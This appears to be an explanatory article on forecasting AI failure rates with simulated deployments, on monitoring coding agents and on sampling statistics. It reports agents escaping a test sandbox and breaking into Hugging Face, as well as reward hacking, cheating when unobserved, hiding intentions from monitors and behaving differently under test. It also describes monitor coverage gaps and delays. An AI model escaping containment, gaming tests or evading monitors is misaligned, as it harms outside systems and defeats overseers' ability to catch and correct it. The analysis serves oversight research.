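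Outside critics have focused more on the system cards than on the paper. In *GPT-5.6*, a review of that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the move from challenging prompts to real traffic because he cares more about how often bad replies occur than whether a determined user can provoke one. He also complains that changes in method make many of OpenAI's measurements impossible to compare with those in earlier cards.

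He mainly objects to judging misbehaviour by the model's written reasoning. He argues that if developers count a lie only when the reasoning reveals an intention to deceive, they will end up with models that hide the intention or are unaware of it. Williams and colleagues accept part of this, and warn that future models may reason less openly. Their check after release would not detect the problem, because if a new model stopped revealing its intentions, the grader would flag fewer lies in both the simulation and real traffic, and the two rates would still agree.

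## Coding agents: simulated tools and monitoring of nearly every run

Replaying a chat is fairly safe because the new model mostly writes text. A coding agent, by contrast, is a language model that works on software by itself, reading files, running commands and using the results to decide what to do next. One run can include hundreds of these actions, or tool calls, and each may change a file or service that later calls depend on. A simulator therefore has to supply a realistic result for every call.

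Simulator errors accumulate over a long run. If a simulator returns the correct result for 99% of calls and its errors are independent, only 13% of runs with 200 calls will have no errors. Some errors, such as a wrong file size, may not affect the run, but a wrong error message can lead the agent to try a repair that it would never have tried on the real system.

Letting an untested agent use the real system would avoid these errors but risk the damage that the simulation is meant to forecast. Building an exact copy of everything the agent might interact with is often impractical.

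### A language model in place of the tools

Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model write the results that the tools would have returned. They tested this on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent, chosen at random from runs for which they had the complete code. In the main test, GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and the newer GPT-5.5 redid the final stage of each run from the same starting point. GPT-5.4 also played the part of the tools, with four aids:

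- The original run. If the new model makes the same call as the old one, it gets the same result, and similar calls get similar results.
- The codebase as it stood at the time. Commands that need no network or other outside system can run for real in an isolated copy.
- A database of tool calls and responses from other runs, which shows what each tool's output usually looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, so the simulator can look things up without changing anything.

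The original run also records failures such as dropped connections. These are worth reproducing because agents often misbehave when a tool unexpectedly fails. But the record is less useful when the new model takes a different path from the old one.

To test realism, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 the real and simulated endings of a run in random order and asked it to pick the real one. If the two were indistinguishable, it would choose the simulated one half the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four.

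This is a large improvement, but a score near 50% could also mean that the judge is bad at telling real endings from simulated ones. The researchers refined the judge's instructions over eight rounds, alternating with the simulator's, but the real and simulated endings came from different models, so a good judge might have told them apart by style alone.

Even a perfect judge could give this score to a simulator that misses an important failure. Suppose real agents delete the wrong file in 1 run in 100, simulated agents never do, and the runs are otherwise alike. The judge picks the real run whenever it contains a deletion and has to guess in the other 99% of comparisons. Simulated runs then win 49.5% of the comparisons, the same score as in the study, even though they would put the deletion rate at zero. If real agents deleted the wrong file in only 1 run in 10,000, the score would be 49.995%,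 and distinguishing that from 50% would take about 380 million comparisons.

Comparing failure rates directly is more informative. When GPT-5.4 redid its own runs with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real internal use. This is good evidence for the simulated environment. However, it's an easier test than forecasting a new model, because a model that repeats its own work can reuse many of the recorded results. Williams and colleagues also forecast rates for GPT-5.5 but don't compare those forecasts with its real runs.

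Simulated runs also need to be as long as real ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it. If each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of going wrong, something goes wrong in 0.05% of 50-action tests and about 2% of 2,000-action runs. The gap widens if the agent gets less careful as it works. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI found its model remembered instructions less reliably in long runs.

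### Simulated users

Agents also deal with people, and developers often have a language model play the user. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that few studies had compared simulated users directly with real ones. Two studies from 2026 made this comparison using τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer requests for a shop or an airline.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people and 31 simulated users, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. An operator who relied on that simulator would expect 22 failures per 100 conversations instead of 36.

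The simulated users were too cooperative: they tended to give all their details at once and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small test on 50 tasks, the researchers used their findings to revise the instructions for a simulated user. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

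As with car crashes, the rate also depends on what counts as a failure. τ-bench counts a conversation as a success if the final database is correct. People judged that 71% of the conversations that failed this check were successful, and that a third of those that passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither count is clearly right, since a customer may not notice a wrong entry in the database.

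In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, which ranged from 0% to 100% success with simulated users. The agent's success rate with simulated users averaged 50% across those levels, fairly close to its 45.2% with people in the United States.

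Larger errors partly cancelled in that average. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 31% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people only 39% of the time. Chance may explain part of these gaps, because the simulated rate for each task came from five runs. An agent with a true success rate of 31% on a task would fail all five runs 16% of the time.

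The simulator was also less accurate for some users than others. The agent succeeded on 39.4% of tasks for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English, and the simulated results were further off for the first group. An operator who applied one simulated success rate to everyone would assign too few reviewers to that group's tasks.

Both studies cover customer service, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to coding. They suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The paired tests of self-driving cars similarly use a few real trials to correct the results of many simulated ones.

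### Checking nearly every run

OpenAI chose to monitor nearly all activity by its own coding agents, so it did not need to forecast a failure rate before choosing a sampling rate. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes the system as of March 2026. GPT-5.4 reviewed each monitored session within 30 minutes of its end, including the agent's tool calls and written reasoning. It assigned a category and severity level to any suspicious behaviour and sent serious cases to people. The system covered more than 99.9% of the traffic.

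Over five months, the monitor checked tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. People had about seven moderate alerts a day to examine, or one for every 30,000 runs if the total was 30 million.

If the monitor caught every failure, finding no highest-severity cases in 30 million runs would put their rate below 1 in 10 million. But OpenAI said it couldn't yet measure with confidence how many failures the monitor misses in ordinary use, so the count doesn't set a firm limit on the rate. The monitor did flag every case that employees had reported separately. If there were 30 such reports, the rule of three would put the share of cases the monitor misses at no more than 10%, but only for misbehaviour that employees notice.

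The remaining 0.1% could be as many as 30,000 runs. These came mainly from custom or local setups, which may differ from the monitored ones in ways that affect risk. A low failure rate in the monitored 99.9% is therefore weak evidence about the unmonitored runs.

### The evaluations that nobody monitored

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the main activity began on 8 July and peaked from 11 to 13 July. An alert from OpenAI's security monitoring led to the discovery on 19 July, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems.

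The monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on these evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The March figure of 99.9% was for internal coding work, so coverage of the evaluations could still be zero. If coding sessions made up half of all runs in which a model could use tools, monitoring 99.9% of those sessions and nothing else would cover only about 50% of the runs. In August, OpenAI described its earlier monitoring as covering "a significant majority" of internal coding-agent use, which is a weaker claim than 99.9%, though the two may count different kinds of use.

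OpenAI has since made this monitoring compulsory for training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For models in the class of Astra, its next and more capable model, the rule also covers all other work with tools. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets a longer-term goal of monitoring every workload in which a model is connected to tools. In August the company was still expanding coverage.

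OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This estimate probably overstates how well the monitor would detect a new kind of incident, because OpenAI used findings from the investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour.

The investigation also showed how much a forecast depends on the setup around the model. In experiments that the technical report calls preliminary, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these evaluations could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. A simulation based on the customer setup could therefore have made the internal evaluations look 100 times safer than they were. A developer needs a separate forecast for each setup in which it runs a model.

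### Why sampling fails for one-off events

The argument for monitoring every run applies to severe one-off events, such as an agent publishing a secret key. If an operator checks a random fraction f of runs with a monitor of sensitivity s, it catches a share fs of these events. Even with a perfect monitor, it misses a share 1 − f. Neither share depends on the failure rate, so a better forecast of that rate can't increase the share caught.

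The table is for an invented company with 200,000 agent runs a day and a monitor with 80% sensitivity. A severe event occurs in 1 run in 10 million, or once every 50 days on average.

| Share of runs checked | Share of events caught | Average events up to the first catch | Average wait for the first catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 125 | 17 years |
| 10% | 8% | 12.5 | 625 days |
| 50% | 40% | 2.5 | 125 days |
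| 100% | 80% | 1.25 | 63 days |

If the events were ten times rarer, the waits would be ten times longer, but the second and third columns would stay the same. Sampling works much better for a failure that appears in many runs, because catching one instance can lead to a fix that prevents the rest.

The economics also differ from those of inspection intervals. Write c for the cost of checking a run, p for the chance that it contains a severe event, and H for the damage that a catch prevents. Checking a fraction f of runs gives an average net benefit per run of

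f × (spH − c)

This is a straight line in f. If spH is greater than c, every check is worth its cost and the operator should check every run. If spH is less than c, no check is worth its cost. A partial sample is therefore never the best choice for runs that all carry the same risk, but when risk varies, an operator can check all of the risky runs and few of the safe ones.

If a check costs $0.10, the company should check every run when a catch prevents more than $1.25 million of damage. This break-even figure is c/(sp), so it rises to $12.5 million if severe events are ten times rarer than forecast. Unlike the formula for inspection intervals, this one has no square root to reduce the effect of forecasting errors. A simulation of 120,000 runs has only a 1.2% chance of containing a severe event, so the company will have to rely largely on judgement. Checking every run is the safer choice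 when the possible damage is far above the break-even figure.

### What full coverage costs

At $0.10 a check, monitoring all 200,000 runs costs $20,000 a day. The time people spend reviewing alerts may cost more. A false-positive rate of 0.1% produces 200 false alarms a day, which take 50 hours to review at 15 minutes each. OpenAI's roughly seven moderate alerts a day are far easier to handle, but a monitor that raises so few may also miss more failures.

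With full coverage, software reads everything employees type to their agents, but in OpenAI's system people see only the sessions that the monitor flags. Measured by how many sessions people see, full automated coverage can be less intrusive than a small manual sample. At the invented company, people reading a random 1% of runs would see 2,000 sessions a day. But full coverage also requires the company to protect a complete record of its sessions, and customers may object to that record more than employees do.

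The more basic problem is that reviewing an action afterwards can't undo it. If an agent deletes a database in the first minute of a ten-hour session, a monitor that reads finished sessions may not report it for ten and a half hours. After the July incident, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour is quick enough to interrupt an intrusion that develops over days, as the one in July did, but too slow to stop a single destructive command.

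Monitoring can also happen during a run. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI built a monitoring system for its long-running model. The system follows the direction of a whole session and can pause it. Codex also has an optional "auto-review" mode, in which another model first examines any action that needs special permission.

A monitor that checks each action before it runs needs a much lower false-positive rate than one that checks whole sessions. If it wrongly stops 1 action in 1,000, it will interrupt 18% of runs with 200 actions. To interrupt only 1% of those runs, it can wrongly stop no more than about 1 action in 20,000. An operator might therefore check only hard-to-reverse actions in advance and review the rest afterwards.

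### What a simulator can still do

Even an operator that monitors every run has to know how many failures the monitor misses, choose when the monitor should raise an alarm, and hire enough people to respond. Simulated runs can help with all three before the operator deploys a new model.

Developers can again measure the monitor's sensitivity by planting failures, if the failures are realistic. OpenAI's monitor got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but the company says the test was easier in several ways than monitoring real use.

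To choose an alarm threshold, the operator also needs to know how many false alarms each threshold would produce. In the example below, the invented company runs its monitor on 200 planted failures and 120,000 ordinary simulated runs. Severity goes up to 4, and each alarm takes 15 minutes to review.

| Raise an alarm at | Planted failures flagged | False alarms in 120,000 runs | False alarms a day in real use | Review time a day |
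|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 4 | 45% | 6 | 10 | 2.5 hours |
| Severity 3 or above | 75% | 60 | 100 | 25 hours |
| Severity 2 or above | 95% | 1,200 | 2,000 | 500 hours |

If a severe event occurs once every 50 days, lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 catches one more event every 167 days, and each extra catch takes about 3,750 hours of review. Lowering it again to 2 catches one more every 250 days, and each of those takes about 119,000 hours. The company would probably choose 3 unless a single missed event could be catastrophic. If severe events were ten times as common, each extra catch would take a tenth of the hours.

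A simulation of this size is large enough for the middle row. The 95% range for the sensitivity is about 69% to 81%, and the false-alarm count is accurate to within about 25%. However, false alarms often come from unusual runs, which simulated tools may fail to reproduce. The company can correct the false-alarm count after a day or two of real use, but correcting the sensitivity is harder because missed failures raise no alarm.

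Simulated runs can also show where people should focus their review. In the evaluation behind the July incident, the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages to one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. A developer could identify such tasks from earlier attempts and have people review more of the runs on them, while the automated monitor continued to check every run.

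Review is useful only if people act on the alarms. A security tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also acknowledges that one of its teams had noticed some of the agents' behaviour in late May. If a monitor flags 90% of severe events and staff respond properly to half of those alarms, a company stops at most 45% of the events. The company can measure how often staff respond properly by sending them alarms from simulated incidents, without warning, and timing how long they take to pause the run.

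## Setting a sampling rate when the simulator may be wrong

Unlike a company that checks every agent run, a company that checks only a sample of its chatbot's replies needs an accurate forecast, because the forecast determines how many replies it reads. The simulator may give the wrong rate for a known failure, leave out a failure that nobody has listed, or run a model that behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested.

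### A wrong rate for a known failure

To have a 95% chance of catching a failure each day, the operator makes about 3/(s × forecast rate) checks, where s is the monitor's sensitivity. If the forecast is k times the true rate, these checks catch 3/k failures on average, and the chance of at least one catch is

1 − e^(−3/k)

The table is for a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 replies and a monitor with 80% sensitivity. Based on these figures, the operator checks about 37,000 replies a day.

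| True rate per 100,000 | Forecast | Catches expected a day | Chance of at least one | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times too high | 0.3 | 26% | 374,000 |
| 3.3 | 3 times too high | 1 | 63% | 112,000 |
| 6.7 | 1.5 times too high | 2 | 86% | 56,000 |
| 10 | Correct | 3 | 95% | 37,000 |
| 100 | 10 times too low | 30 | Almost 100% | 3,700 |

A forecast of the failure rate that is 1.5 times too high does little harm. If the forecast is 10 times too high, monitoring catches no failures on about three days in four, and the operator may conclude that the failure has stopped occurring.

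A forecast that is too low leads to more checks than necessary, which wastes money but doesn't hide the failure. It is more dangerous if the low forecast convinces the operator that the failure isn't worth watching. An operator who tracked only failures forecast at 5 per 100,000 or more would have ignored calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, which turned out to be 21 times as common as forecast. To avoid this, the operator can have the monitor look for every listed failure in the same sample of replies and use the forecasts only to set the sample size. This adds grading work but doesn't require more samples.

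OpenAI's errors for GPT-5.4 were mostly in this direction. The largest overestimate among Williams and colleagues' 20 forecasts was for self-harm, at 5.5 per 100,000 against a real rate of 3.7, or about 1.5 times too high. If the monitor was as sensitive as assumed, a daily sample based on any one of those forecasts would have had at least an 86% chance of catching the failure it covered.

### Safety factors and a range of rates

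The simplest protection against an overestimated failure rate is a safety factor. For example, the operator can divide the forecast by 2 and make twice as many checks. The chance of catching a failure then stays at 95% or more as long as the forecast is no more than twice the true rate.

Past forecasts can help in choosing the factor. A factor of 1.5 would have been enough for all 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts. But even if their errors were independent, up to 14% of future forecasts could overestimate by more than a factor of 1.5, at 95% confidence. The errors probably aren't independent, because all 20 came from the same software and model. A factor of 2 or 3 is more cautious, especially after a change to the simulator.

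Safety factors require too many checks when forecasts are very uncertain. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the riskiest query for dangerous information were off by an average factor of about 50. A safety factor that large would raise the 37,000 daily checks to 1.9 million.

The operator can also replace the single forecast with a range of plausible failure rates, and aim for a 95% chance of catching a failure, averaged over that range. The gamma distribution, which describes positive quantities, is convenient for this. Its two settings, *a* and *b*, act like a past record of *a* failures in *b* replies. The average rate is *a*/*b*, and for a given average, a larger *a* means a narrower range.

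With a = 2 and b = 20,000, the average is 10 per 100,000, as in the forecast, and the rate has a 95% probability of being between 1.2 and 28 per 100,000. For n checks, the chance of no catch, averaged over the whole curve, is

(b / (b + sn))^a

Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

n = (b/s) × (0.05^(−1/a) − 1)

In the example, n is 25,000 × 3.47, or about 87,000 checks. That is 2.3 times the number needed if the forecast were known to be exactly right, so the range implies a safety factor of 2.3. The operator still has to judge how wide the range should be, ideally from how far off earlier forecasts were.

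### Updating from live counts

After launch, the operator can combine the forecast with the failures that the monitor catches. If the true failure rate is θ, the probability of K catches in n checks is proportional to θ^K × e^(−snθ). The gamma curve is proportional to θ^(a−1) × e^(−bθ). Multiplying the two gives another gamma curve, with

new a = a + K

new b = b + sn

On the first day, the operator makes 87,000 checks, which should produce about seven catches if the forecast is right. If there are only two, the new a is 2 + 2, or 4, and the new b is 20,000 + 0.8 × 87,000, or 89,600. The estimated rate falls to 4/89,600, or 4.5 per 100,000. The table also shows a second day with four catches.

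| | Estimated rate per 100,000 | 95% range | Checks for the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 10 | 1.2 to 28 | 87,000 |
| After day 1 (2 catches) | 4.5 | 1.2 to 9.8 | 125,000 |
| After day 2 (4 catches) | 4.2 | 1.8 to 7.6 | 108,000 |

The number of checks rises after the first day because a rarer failure is harder to catch, then falls after the second day because the estimate has become more certain.

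If the operator kept finding nothing, the formula would give larger and larger samples, so the operator also needs to decide what failure rate is acceptable. After two days of 87,000 checks each with no failures caught, there would be a 95% probability that the rate is below 3 per 100,000. If that is low enough, the operator can stop sampling specifically for this failure and rely on a smaller general sample.

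Live counts also correct for some errors in the monitor's assumed sensitivity. If the monitor catches 40% of failures instead of the assumed 80%, the estimated failure rate will settle at half the true rate. But the number of checks needed for a catch depends only on sensitivity times failure rate, which live catches measure directly, so the sampling plan still ends up about right. This doesn't help if the monitor can't detect the failure at all.

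A long record makes the estimate slow to change. Suppose the rate holds steady at 4 per 100,000 for 30 days, with 100,000 checks a day, and then jumps to 16. A week later, the estimate would still be only 6.3. If the operator multiplies both a and b by 0.8 each day before adding the new results, old results gradually lose their influence and the estimate after a week is 13.5. However, the estimate also varies more at random, with a typical error before the jump of about 19% instead of 10%. Le and colleagues handled old data more simply in their border simulations, by keeping only the two most recent reporting periods. When a new model replaces the old one, the operator should start again from a new forecast.

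### Estimating what the audit missed

The operator can use live counts to correct the estimated rate of a failure only if someone is counting that failure. They can still estimate the combined rate of failures that nobody has listed, using a method from ecology.

If many species in an ecologist's collection of forest insects appear only once, there are probably many more to find, but if every species appears dozens of times, few common ones are likely to be missing. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, applies this reasoning to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software to find bugs. He treats each kind of behaviour as a species and each input as an insect.

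The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, says how likely the next sample is to show an unseen type:

chance of an unseen type ≈ f₁/n

Here n is the sample size and f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. If we remove one reply from the sample, its type will be missing from the rest only if it was seen exactly once. So f₁ of the n replies have a type that appears in none of the others, and the next reply should be of a new type with probability about f₁/n.

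Suppose an audit of 700,000 replies finds several kinds of failure, four of which appear only once. The chance that the next reply shows a kind of failure not seen in the audit is about 4/700,000, or 0.57 per 100,000. In a service with 10 million replies a day, that means about 57 failures a day of kinds the audit never found. Because this estimate is based on only four cases, the true number could easily be 15 or 150.

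Böhme also gives formulas for what a larger sample would find. If f₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice, the number of unseen types is about f₁²/(2f₂). If two kinds of failure appeared twice in the audit, about four kinds remain unseen. By these formulas, doubling the audit to 1.4 million replies would find two or three of them and reduce the unseen failures from 57 to about 21 a day. This is probably optimistic, because the formula for unseen types gives a minimum. The sample contains no evidence of types much rarer than those in it.

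If the audit finds nothing outside the existing list, as happened with GPT-5.4's real traffic, the rule of three is a better guide than a Good-Turing estimate of zero. For 700,000 replies, it gives an upper limit of about 43 replies a day for all new kinds of failure combined. This assumes that the audit would recognise even a single case, whereas OpenAI's registered plan required ten.

The Good-Turing estimate has several limits:

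- It assumes that use doesn't change. If the developer adds a tool the day after the audit, the estimate doesn't cover failures involving that tool.
- It covers only failures that the auditor can recognise. Böhme gives the example of an input that lets an attacker gain extra privileges on a computer. A fuzzer without a detector for this kind of attack can trigger it and record nothing unusual.
- It depends on how finely the auditor divides failures into types. If the auditor treats an invented search result and an invented file as one type, it may have appeared twice, while as two types each appeared once.
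- It requires independent samples, so the auditor should count conversations instead of replies when a failure tends to affect whole conversations.

The estimate also doesn't distinguish harmless failures from dangerous ones, so fifty-seven unseen failures a day could all be odd formatting or could include a leaked password.

The same calculation can test the simulator. Suppose an audit of 200,000 simulated replies finds two kinds of failure that appear only once each. The first 700,000 real replies should then contain about seven failures of kinds unseen in the simulation. If the auditor finds 30 such failures, the simulator probably fails to reproduce some part of real use.

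### Dividing checks between random and targeted samples

Good-Turing estimates, the rule of three and live updates all require a sample in which every reply has the same chance of selection, or a known chance that the operator can correct for. A sample of only the replies that the simulator flags as risky can't reveal failures among the rest. Similarly, Le and colleagues recommend random surveys of low-risk imported goods, because inspectors otherwise can't tell whether the risk is still low.

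Suppose the operator can run 100,000 checks a day. A known failure occurs 100 times a day, and the simulator correctly predicts that 80 of these occur in the 5% of replies that involve a web search. Another failure, which the simulator doesn't predict, occurs 1,000 times a day and only in the other 95%. The monitor detects 80% of the failures of either kind that it checks. The table shows what happens if the operator checks some replies at random from all traffic and uses the remaining checks on replies that involve a search.

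| Share of checks made at random | Known failures caught a day | Unlisted failures caught a day | Chance of catching an unlisted failure within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.8 | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 12.2 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 20% | 10.4 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 50% | 6.8 | 4 | 98% |
| 100% | 0.8 | 8 | Almost 100% |

Making 20% of the checks random means catching about a fifth fewer cases of the known failure, but it usually reveals the other failure within a day. A grader with a fixed list of failures might miss the other failure, so the random sample also needs an open-ended audit.

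The operator can choose the number of random checks by deciding how rare an unlisted failure to look for and how quickly to find it:

random checks a day = 3 / (s × rate × days)

A 95% chance of catching a 1-in-100,000 failure within a week requires about 53,000 random checks a day. The same chance within a month requires about 12,500 a day. The operator can use the remaining checks on cases the simulator flags as risky.

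The random sample also shows whether the simulator is right about where failures occur. If it is, about 10 of every 12 failures in the sample should involve a search. If only 3 do, the operator should move checks away from searches.

Adversarial testing, in which people or other models try to make a system fail, is also a form of targeted sampling. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports OpenAI's view, published in December 2026, that the findings of its automated adversarial auditors depend on the auditors' access and resources and don't show how often the problems occur in real use. An operator can add the failures these auditors find to the monitor's list, but needs random checks to find out how common those failures are.

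### Does the model know it is in a simulation?

Even with realistic inputs, a simulation can mislead if the model notices that it isn't in real use. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model judged whether each conversation came from real use or a test. One monitor flagged written reasoning that mentioned that someone was testing the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor flagged "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor the reply.

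| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

Traditional tests were easy to recognise, often because they looked like exam questions or asked for a file called solution.py. When the detector mistook real conversations for tests, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. By all three measures, the simulation was far closer to real use than the traditional tests.

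This was a fairly easy version of the problem, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. An unreleased model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the previous replies, and it might notice the difference in style. The detector also looked for general signs of a test. A model that knew about replays could look for other clues, such as search results that don't fit the date.

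A more basic objection is that similar detection rates don't show similar behaviour in rare, high-stakes cases. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 gives the model a chance to do serious harm. The 224,000 simulated conversations that the detector read would include about 22 of these. If the model recognised all 22 as simulated and behaved well only for that reason, the overall detection rate would rise by at most 0.01 percentage points, which is less than the 0.05 points or so that it varies by chance. The match between 5.12% and 5.38% is therefore good evidence about ordinary conversations but almost no evidence about the 22 high-stakes ones. To learn more, a developer would have to collect many high-stakes conversations and measure detection and behaviour in those alone.

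### Newer models and coding agents

The match was less close for a newer model working as a coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. Astra's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original runs. The original runs came from several models, so the comparison with real use isn't exact. More reassuringly, metagaming was almost equally common in simulation and real use.

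How much Astra's awareness of being tested distorts the simulated failure rate depends on which runs it affects. If Astra suspected a test in a random 9.6% of runs and always behaved well in those, the simulation would understate its failure rate by only about a tenth. But the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 runs, while Astra showed awareness of being tested in about 5,200. If 34 of those 5,200 runs would have involved serious misbehaviour in real use, the true failure rate would be twice the simulated one.

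OpenAI partly addressed this by removing the runs in which either model's reasoning showed awareness. In the remaining runs, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer in all runs, so the comparison doesn't seem to depend on the awareness stated in their reasoning. But the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than earlier models' reasoning does, so it may also reveal less of its awareness.

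Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found that the model showed awareness in writing of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

### Awareness can raise or lower the failure rate

A model can behave worse in a test than in real use, although the usual worry is the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar real situations. The test measures whether an agent respects a warning or restriction it meets during a task. All six models did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026)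 reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real ones, but what they thought the test was for seems to have mattered more. Infobae reports that they respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they guessed the purpose correctly. When they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their working material, they respected it only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions.

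Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment, which is stronger evidence than these correlations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose substantially improved its results, and telling it the wrong purpose made them substantially worse. The real and test situations were only roughly matched, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

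A small experiment on Anthropic's Fable models had a different result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested them in an environment that offered a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work covered one environment and took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a forecast of Fable 5.2's cheating rate could be nearly five times too low if it came from tests the model recognised as tests.

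Evaluation awareness can make a forecast too high or too low, so an operator can't correct for it by always moving the forecast in the same direction. If a model fails 54% of the time in a test and 34% in real use, the forecast is 1.6 times too high, and a sample sized for a 95% chance of catching a failure has only an 85% chance. If the forecast is five times too low, the sample will be larger than needed, unless the operator takes the low forecast as a reason not to check at all.

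Replaying real conversations should reduce these problems, because the conversations weren't designed as tests. But Infobae reports that OpenAI warns a model may still recognise a replay if the simulated tools give inconsistent results, and that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may not be for the next. Developers have to repeat the awareness measurements for each new model.

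Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. In simulated cybersecurity tasks run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes noticed actual flaws in the simulation. The institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacked only targets it had correctly identified as simulated, the attacks would be weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their assigned task. A developer shouldn't dismiss a failure just because the model thought its environment was simulated.

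Deliberate evasion would be harder to detect. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* shows that models can take a chosen action at a chosen low probability, so a malicious model could misbehave too rarely for a limited test to reveal it.

The best check on all these problems is to compare simulated and real rates for the same failures after release. This works for failures common enough to count, but an operator with enough resources should still check every run for rare and severe ones.

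### How far to trust a simulator

The strongest argument for using a simulator is that a sampling plan can tolerate large errors in the simulator's forecast. Before any measurement, a failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, so the number of checks needed could vary by a factor of 10,000. A forecast that is accurate to within a factor of ten removes most of that uncertainty.

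Even a failure-rate forecast that is 10 times too high mainly causes delay. If the expected number of catches falls from 3 a day to 0.3, the average wait for the first catch rises from 8 hours to a little over 3 days, and the chance of at least one catch in a week is still 88%. The operator can then use live counts to correct the sampling rate. Without a simulator, the operator would have to start from the previous model's failure rate or a guess, and would need to make the same corrections.

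This argument is convincing for a failure that happens many times a day and does limited harm each time. It's much weaker for a catastrophe, because the first failure counted in live traffic may be the one the operator wanted to prevent. Simulated rates for such events are also almost impossible to verify. To observe ten failures that occur once in 10 million replies, the operator would have to run a perfect monitor on all of the service's traffic for about ten days. All 20 categories in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 study occurred at least 2 times in 100,000 replies, so the simulation's accuracy there is weak evidence of its accuracy for events hundreds of times rarer. OpenAI presents deployment simulation as a complement to adversarial testing and to targeted work on rare risks.

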